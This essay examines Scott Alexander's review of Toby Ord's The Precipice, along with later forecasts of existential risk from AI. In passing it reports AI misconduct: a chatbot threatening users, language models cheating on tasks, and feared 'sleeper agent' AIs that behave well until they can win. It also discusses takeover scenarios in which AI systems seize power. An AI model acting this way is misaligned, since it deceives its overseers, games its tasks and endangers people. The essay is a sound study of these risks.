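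Bugmaster agreed that general AI was possible in principle, because human brains already have general intelligence, but doubted that an AI could then rapidly improve itself until it had godlike powers. Loriot, another sceptic, added that enthusiasts ignored known limits on computation, which make some problems hard however clever the machine is. The reply was that humans can't solve those problems either, and this hasn't stopped them from cutting down forests and building cities, so an AI would only need to be better than people, not to overcome those limits. That seems a good answer to Loriot, though it doesn't show that an AI would improve quickly.

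Chris Smith's objection to putting numbers on ignorance applied to both Ord and the sceptics Ord describes. After Alexander replied that any choice implies an estimate, another commenter asked what use a number is if the uncertainty around it runs from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent. Someone objected that a probability has no error bars of that sort, and that a less confident forecaster should move closer to 50 percent. This works for an election with two candidates, but applied to AI it would mean that the less people know, the closer their estimate of the risk should be to 1 in 2, which is what Bugmaster had found absurd.

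### Fodor's critique

A much more detailed attack on the estimate came later in 2020 from James Fodor, in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*. He complains that Ord never explains how he got his numbers. Ord even says they aren't simply a summary of the book's arguments, which makes them very hard to check. So Fodor splits the risk from AI into four steps and estimates each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

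| Step | Fodor's estimate |
|---|---|
| Someone develops AI that outperforms people at essentially everything this century | 50% |
| It gains the power to dominate humanity | 10% |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% |

The product is 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure.

Fodor argues that intelligence isn't enough to gain power. Human intelligence has hardly changed in 10,000 years while human power has grown enormously, because people learned to cooperate on a large scale and build on earlier work. Ord mentions Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan as individuals who gained a large share of world power. Fodor replies that none of them was the greatest mind of his generation, and that they mostly took over existing organisations by winning loyalty or causing fear. On motive, he says Ord assumes a machine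 that maximises a reward, while humans often settle for good enough. He adds that an AI that took over might later change its values, so its rule needn't be permanent.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed strongly in the comments. He argued that an AI could deal with people through a screen, as people were already doing during the pandemic. He also saw less than a 1 percent chance that an AI hostile enough to subjugate humanity would later relent. Using Fodor's steps, he got about 1 percent, which rose to about 8 percent when he allowed for many AI systems seizing power together instead of one alone. His final figure is 160 times Fodor's, and a factor of ten comes from the last of Fodor's steps.

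Shah seems right about the last step. Fodor's method is more open than Ord's but no more reliable, because he gets the three 10 percents by calling each step "unlikely" and taking that to mean 10 percent. If he had used 30 percent for each, his answer would be 1.4 percent, 27 times as high. He says that nobody should take the numbers very seriously.

A third participant broadly agreed with Shah but admitted that no source online made the case for AI being dangerous "in a satisfactory way". The participant said the pieces of that case were in people's heads and private notes. If so, Alexander assumed too quickly that his readers knew the arguments.

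### Ord and Alexander since 2020

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord calls the overall picture for AI mixed. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games. Language models had since replaced these as the leading systems, and they are not inherently agents, so the scenario he had focused on "doesn't directly apply". Unlike the game-playing systems, they were also trained on a vast amount of writing about what people value. Ord says the remaining problem is "making them care". He thought their abilities might level off near the human range, because they learn from human writing, but he also expected people to turn them into powerful agents.

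Ord feared that competition between AI labs, which had become competition between the largest companies on Earth, would push them toward risky releases and make it harder to stop. He mentioned Microsoft's chatbot, which had threatened some of its users. Governance had improved much more than he expected. The United States had imposed controls on chip exports, leading researchers had issued public warnings, and 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration at a British summit on AI safety.

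Ord gave no new number. He said that the old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and that none had "moved that far". Anything between about 3 and 32 percent rounds to 1 in 10 this way, so the risk could have doubled without changing the figure. He doesn't seem to have published another estimate since.

Alexander was more forthcoming in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). He put the chance that AI kills everyone at around 33 percent, but admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. He hoped that more or less cooperative AI systems as clever as Einstein would arrive before any that could wipe out humanity, and would help solve the problem. He worried most that some of these helpers might be "sleeper agents", which behave well until they have a chance to win. The same post gives other people's estimates, from 2 percent for the computer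 scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI.

By June 2026, in *My AI Opinions*, Alexander was down to a 20 percent chance that the first AIs too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity. Language models had turned out "surprisingly friendly", though many also cheated on their tasks. He says the true figure might be a few points higher or lower, and concedes that he may be attached to 20 percent because it "doesn't sound too high or too low".

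Alexander's later estimate of 20 percent is more comparable to Ord's 1 in 5 than to his 1 in 10, since both assume that the powerful AI already exists. It is narrower than Ord's figure because it covers only elimination. If humanity escapes that, Alexander sees a further 30 percent chance that its potential is permanently curtailed, for example by a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a war along the way. Together these make 44 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). Some of that would belong in other rows of Ord's table, but Alexander is still much less optimistic than he was in the 2020 review.

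### What experts and forecasters think

Surveys of AI risk often measure different things, and estimates for extinction should be lower than those for existential catastrophe. The table below includes a 2022 forecasting tournament of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events). *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger tried to work out why. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is about a group made up largely of junior AI professionals.

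| Who answered | Outcome | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI cuts the population below 5,000 | By 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI cuts the population below 5,000 | By 2100 | Median 3% |
| Sceptics in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts in the collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | 20% |
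| AI researchers, 2023 | Advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as extinction | Long run | 38–51% of them gave at least a 10% chance |
| Epoch AI's forecasters | AI better than people at every task leads to extremely bad outcomes | Whenever it arrives | Three-quarters gave over 10% |
| 59 attendees of an event, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

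The last group answered a survey posted for the effective altruism community, so people who already worry about AI are probably overrepresented in it. The survey question, as worded, also covers causes other than AI. The superforecasters have the best general forecasting record, but nobody has a record of predicting existential catastrophes.

These answers are also not all independent of Ord. MichaelA warned in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that people might anchor on the book's numbers, staying too close to them because they had seen them first. A participant in the 2022 tournament suspected that this had happened there. The question's background material gave Ord's 10 percent, and this participant, whose own figure was 22 percent, thought others had treated Ord's as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to go higher.

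Individual estimates from the autumn of 2026 are often higher. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic gives more than 10 percent within a decade. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Hubinger and sarcastically asks why not just make up a number, the same complaint Chris Smith made six years earlier.

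Newer forecasts also cover political disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI advances rapidly, two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Such a change would be terrible, but not necessarily permanent.

### The 1 in 2 premise in late 2026

Ord's 1 in 2 now looks too low. By 2023, the surveyed AI researchers had revised their forecast to a 50 percent chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047. Their 50 percent date for the automation of all occupations had moved from 2164 to 2116 in a single year, so even that later date now falls within Ord's century. The February 2026 respondents' median forecast for AI that could automate over 90 percent of jobs was 2033.

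Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge work by 2034, and a 75 percent chance by 2045. This is an easier test than Ord's because it leaves out manual jobs. But he expects AI smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields to follow within about four years. He thinks current systems are already clever enough for most office work, but confusion, made-up facts and a poor grasp of their situation hold them back. The length of the tasks they can complete has been growing exponentially.

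If the chance of such AI by 2120 is 9 in 10, and the 1 in 5 stays the same, Ord's method gives 18 percent. But there is no particular reason for the 1 in 5 to stay the same. Friendlier models should lower it, while racing and less time to prepare should raise it. Alexander thinks having a really good safety team rather than a rushed, mediocre one could make a difference of 20 percentage points, as much as his whole estimate. If bholly's 1 in 100 replaced the 1 in 5, the risk would still be under 1 percent, however soon the AI arrives.

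## The priority given to AI, the advice to readers and the review's reach

AI is the largest risk in Ord's table, but the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on. Alexander reports that AI ranks highest but doesn't compare how hard the risks are to reduce or how many people already work on each. Neither he nor Ord says that "we should stop worrying about asteroids, and start worrying about AI", which Bugmaster, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, took to be the conclusion.

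Alexander leaves out the formula Ord's book gives for this comparison. The value of spending another dollar on a problem is the problem's importance times its tractability times its neglectedness. Importance is the value of solving the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a one percent increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which another dollar increases those resources, so it is high when the problem has little funding.

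Suppose climate change gets a thousand times as much money as AI safety (a made-up ratio). Ord thinks AI is a hundred times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. If the problems were otherwise equally important and equally tractable, a dollar would do 100,000 times as much good in AI safety. But if nobody knew how to do anything useful about AI, a dollar spent on it would do no good, however likely the catastrophe.

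One commenter, JPNunez, thought this was more or less the position in 2020, and argued that people in 1500 could have worried about aerial bombardment but would have ended up with theories about fighting dragons and winged horses. Someone replied that researchers would have to work out safety as they developed AI, and that the job for now was to make sure people would care about it when the time came. That is a reasonable answer, but it justifies a fairly small effort. JPNunez's objection is much weaker in 2026, because researchers now have powerful systems to study.

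Chris Smith made a different objection, that putting probabilities on ignorance distorts how effective altruists choose between causes. He linked to his article on the "optimizer's curse". If someone ranks options by rough estimates, the top option is likely to be one whose estimate was too high. If ten charities are equally good but their estimates are slightly wrong, one will still rank first, entirely because of the error. Another commenter said that this was easy to correct by looking at past results, but there are no past results for existential catastrophes.

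Ord's ranking may have this problem. If his AI estimate is too high by the factor of 3 that he allows for, the risk from AI equals the risk from engineered pandemics. Both would still be much higher than the risk from nuclear war, so Ord's numbers make a much stronger case for working on AI and pandemics than for putting AI first.

### Asteroid deflection

In one case, Alexander separates the size of a risk from the value of working on it. He reports that Ord isn't sure whether people should study how to deflect asteroids. The technology for pushing an asteroid away from Earth would also let bad people push one towards it. The chance of a natural strike by a dinosaur-killer in the next century is 1 in 150 million. Nobody knows the chance of a deliberate strike, but Alexander notes that "there are a lot of numbers higher than 1/150 million". He concludes that studying deflection probably makes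 things worse.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody with this technology would try to use it as a weapon. Even if the research removed the natural risk completely, it would do more harm than good unless the attempt had less than a 1 in 150,000 chance of succeeding, which is hard to be sure of. The condition is easier to meet with the 1 in a million risk in Ord's table, because the attempt could then have up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

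One commenter asked whether people who could redirect asteroids could also detect a "terror-rock" and deflect it long before it arrived. This seems a good point, since moving an asteroid takes years and is hard to hide, though it assumes the defenders have the technology too. Smaller asteroids are another reason to want deflection. They hit much more often and could destroy a city, but a calculation about existential risk leaves them out because they don't threaten humanity.

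Ord is more cautious than Alexander's summary suggests. He calls a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely and says only that it may still be the bigger risk. NASA has since gone ahead with the research. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and measurably changed its orbit.

### The same argument against AI safety

Alexander reports that Ord would like the world to spend between 0.1 and 1 percent of its total product on reducing existential risk. A commenter misread this as a proposal to spend at least 1 percent, or about $800 billion, on AI, but 1 percent is the top of Ord's range and the money is for all existential risks. Someone replied, fairly but without correcting the misreading, that actual spending on AI risk was a few dozen people's salaries, so the world was doing far too little even if Ord's figure was a thousand times too high.

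Another commenter applied the asteroid argument to the same 1 percent, arguing that spending it on AI safety would be like spending it on asteroid deflection, and in some ways worse. A researcher with a billion dollars might create a dangerous AI by mistake, or discover something that helped somebody else create one. The commenter added that people could stop researching AI and smaller transistors, whereas asteroids will keep coming whatever people do, and that anyone who really thought AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons ought to oppose open research on it.

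One reply agreed and went further. For every person who worries about an all-powerful AI, there may be a hundred equally clever people who hear only that a machine that grants wishes is possible. If so, warning about AI could be counterproductive. (This commenter didn't believe that such an AI was possible, and so wasn't worried.)

Others argued about whether a halt could work. One thought it was hopeless because the sciences are so connected, and said that to prevent nuclear weapons, governments would have had to suppress atomic physics and perhaps arrest anyone who built a cloud chamber. Another asked whether the major powers could at least stop the production of better microprocessors. The answer was that they perhaps could if they all agreed, but North Korea and various militaries might carry on in secret. The questioner doubted that this would matter much, because a black-market chip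 that was 1 percent better would be no use to anyone, and a real advantage would take dozens or hundreds of such improvements.

None of this quite deals with the comparison to asteroids, which I think fails on the numbers.

Asteroid deflection research is doubtful because the natural risk is so small that almost any side effect would be bigger. If the risk from AI is 1 in 10, the side effects of a programme that cuts it by a tenth would have to add a full percentage point of risk to cancel the benefit. For asteroids, side effects 1.5 million times smaller would cancel the same proportional cut. Companies will also keep building AI whether or not anyone pays for safety research.

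Later events have supported the worry about side effects, though. People who said they were concerned about AI's dangers founded OpenAI and Anthropic, which went on to build some of the most capable systems in the world. Other companies would have built powerful AI anyway, so it is hard to say how much difference this made. Even so, a donor should ask how much a safety project will add to AI's abilities as well as to its safety.

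### Why people do too little

Alexander gives three reasons why humanity will do too little about existential risks. The first is free riding. Everyone benefits when somebody reduces a risk, including those who contributed nothing, so each person or country would rather leave the work to others. He says this has already happened with climate treaties.

A commenter wondered why, in that case, governments should pay. If the danger is real, rich people have every reason to deal with it themselves, and asking for public money looks like "rent seeking". Someone answered that Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and a few other rich people had already kept the AI risk community funded for years. But governments have far more money, and only they can disarm nuclear weapons or monitor another state's bioweapons. Bugmaster objected that the government's money belongs to taxpayers, and wanted to see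 a detailed plan showing how many lives it would save. Bugmaster was asking for evidence of tractability, which the review doesn't supply.

The second reason is scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel much the same about disasters of very different sizes. Alexander suggests that people should plausibly put a thousand times more resources into preventing a billion deaths than into preventing a million, and even more into preventing extinction, but that they probably won't.

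His third reason is availability bias, which makes people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. He predicted that governments would prepare impressively for respiratory pandemics for the next decade or two, while ignoring equally predictable dangers such as solar flares and megadroughts. Governments would be even harder to interest in things that had never happened, including AI disasters.

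Recent examples can also lead people to underestimate a risk. One commenter recalled that the 2009 swine flu pandemic turned out to be mild. Critics accused governments of wasting money and the World Health Organization of being alarmist, and the commenter suspected that this had affected the response to COVID-19. People who warn about AI face the same difficulty, because a warning that seems premature may make the next one easier to dismiss.

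Alexander also uses the Manhattan Project as an example of half-hearted effort. Its physicists correctly concluded that a bomb wouldn't ignite the nitrogen in the air, but they also thought lithium-7 was safe. A later American bomb that contained it was much more powerful than expected and killed bystanders. Alexander says the lithium-7 fused, but a commenter explained that it split, releasing tritium, which fused with the deuterium in the bomb and made the explosion about two and a half times as large as predicted. Either way, the experts made a serious mistake, but it is better evidence for Alexander's point about broken models than for his claim that people don't take the risks seriously.

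### What Alexander tells readers to do

Alexander gives ordinary people the usual advice of effective altruism. Those with suitable talents should look at 80,000 Hours and consider a career in existential risk. He mentions scientists who might capture carbon or "understand AI", people in politics who could push countries to take fewer risks, and philosophers and journalists who could keep the subject in people's minds. Diplomats, economists and teachers can help indirectly by making the world more stable or training others, though Ord warns that most people who want to help should work on the risks directly. Everyone else can keep an ordinary job and give some of their income, traditionally 10 percent, to charities working on these risks.

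AI is only one item on this list, and it disappears from the next one. Alexander picks out five specific requests from Ord's appendix for policymakers:

- restart nuclear disarmament treaties
- take nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert
- bring the United States back into the Paris climate agreement
- give more money to the Biological Weapons Convention
- make companies that synthesise DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, as 80 percent already did

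None of these is about AI. Ord's appendix does include AI, but there he mostly asks for research and for exploring options for international governance. Alexander was looking for concrete actions, and in 2020 there were few. A reader who wanted to help reduce the largest risk would have found only a career website and the words "understand AI".

80,000 Hours has since narrowed its priorities. In 2025, it announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well, because it thought such AI could plausibly come by 2030. It kept its older material on other problems, but a reader who followed Alexander's advice today would find AI treated as the main priority.

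Alexander's argument for the priority also changed. In the review, it rests on the vast number of people who might live in the future. In a 2022 post comparing longtermism with existential risk, he argued that the two rarely lead to different choices in practice, and that it is simpler to tell people that they and everyone they know might die. This simpler argument suits AI particularly well because, if a disaster could come within a few decades, most of its victims are already alive, and people can want to prevent it without a theory about distant generations.

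### How much to spend

Alexander says that the Biological Weapons Convention has a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant, and that the world spends less on preventing existential risk than on ice cream. A commenter put the ice cream market at $57 billion. If 1 percent of world product is $800 billion, the bottom of Ord's target range for spending on existential risk is $80 billion, which is more than the commenter's figure for ice cream.

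What counts towards the target is less clear. Another commenter asked why basic science and medical research shouldn't count, since they showed that the risk from asteroids is small, and they might some day stop an engineered disease. If they count, the world may already be within Ord's range. The target is only meaningful if it is limited to work aimed mainly at existential risk.

Jones (2025) suggests in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that spending far more could be worthwhile for AI alone. During the pandemic, the United States effectively gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or roughly 6 percent of GDP.

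This calculation counts only people now alive, so it avoids the dispute about future generations. The result is the most that would be worth paying to remove the whole 1 percent risk. Removing only a tenth of that risk would be worth a tenth as much, and the spending would be worth nothing if nobody knew how to reduce the risk. Jones also uses American values for a life, which poorer countries couldn't afford to apply. His argument makes Ord's range look modest, though it doesn't show that the world could usefully spend even that much on AI safety.

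### Who the review reached

Ord's publicist evidently thought Alexander's readers were worth reaching. Their comment thread on Slate Star Codex is many times longer than the review. AI is the largest topic, though it probably takes up less than half of the thread. Commenters also argue about nuclear winter, whether new diseases become milder, and whether never being born is bad for anyone.

A long thread isn't good evidence of new interest, however. A few regulars wrote much of the discussion of AI, and they had clearly discussed it before. Bugmaster begins, "My opinions on AI risk are probably getting tiresome by now", and others refer to arguments from earlier threads. One commenter on nuclear war summarised what "we're thinking of at the FHI", Ord's own institute, and so already knew the subject before reading the review.

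A few comments suggest how the review affected interest in the book. One commenter wanted to know whether Ord dealt with the non-identity problem, a puzzle about whether a choice can wrong future people who would never have existed without it, and said "I may have to pick it up" if he had good arguments. Another thought the review made the book sound as if its facts came "straight from pop culture". A third called raising money for AI risk a scam. The review may have put some people off, though commenters are a small and unusually argumentative part of any readership.

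The review also circulated beyond the blog. Play Podcasts lists a 34-minute reading by Jeremiah Prophet, episode 297 of the blog's podcast, though this doesn't show how many people listened. Readers' votes gave a copy on the effective altruism forum 39 points, but it has no comments, which suggests most of the conversation happened elsewhere. Bayesian Investor was still recommending the review in November 2020. He already knew the field and thought earlier books had covered most of Ord's ideas in a less organised form. His recommendation shows the review was useful as a summary, and perhaps as a substitute for the book.

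People had other ways of finding the book. One reader, who reviewed it in *The Precipice Book Review*, read it in a local effective altruism book club, already convinced by the movement's arguments about poverty and animals but less so by those about the long-term future. 80,000 Hours has also given free copies to people who joined its mailing list. These readers might also have read Alexander's review, or might never have heard of it.

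Sales figures wouldn't show the review's effect, because the American edition had come out only about a week earlier, and any rise in early April could be due to either the release or the review. The effective altruism community's survey has asked people how they got involved, with Slate Star Codex as one of the possible answers, but someone who chose it could have been thinking of any of Alexander's posts since 2013. The blog's 2020 reader survey couldn't show the effect either, since Alexander published the results in January, before the book came out.
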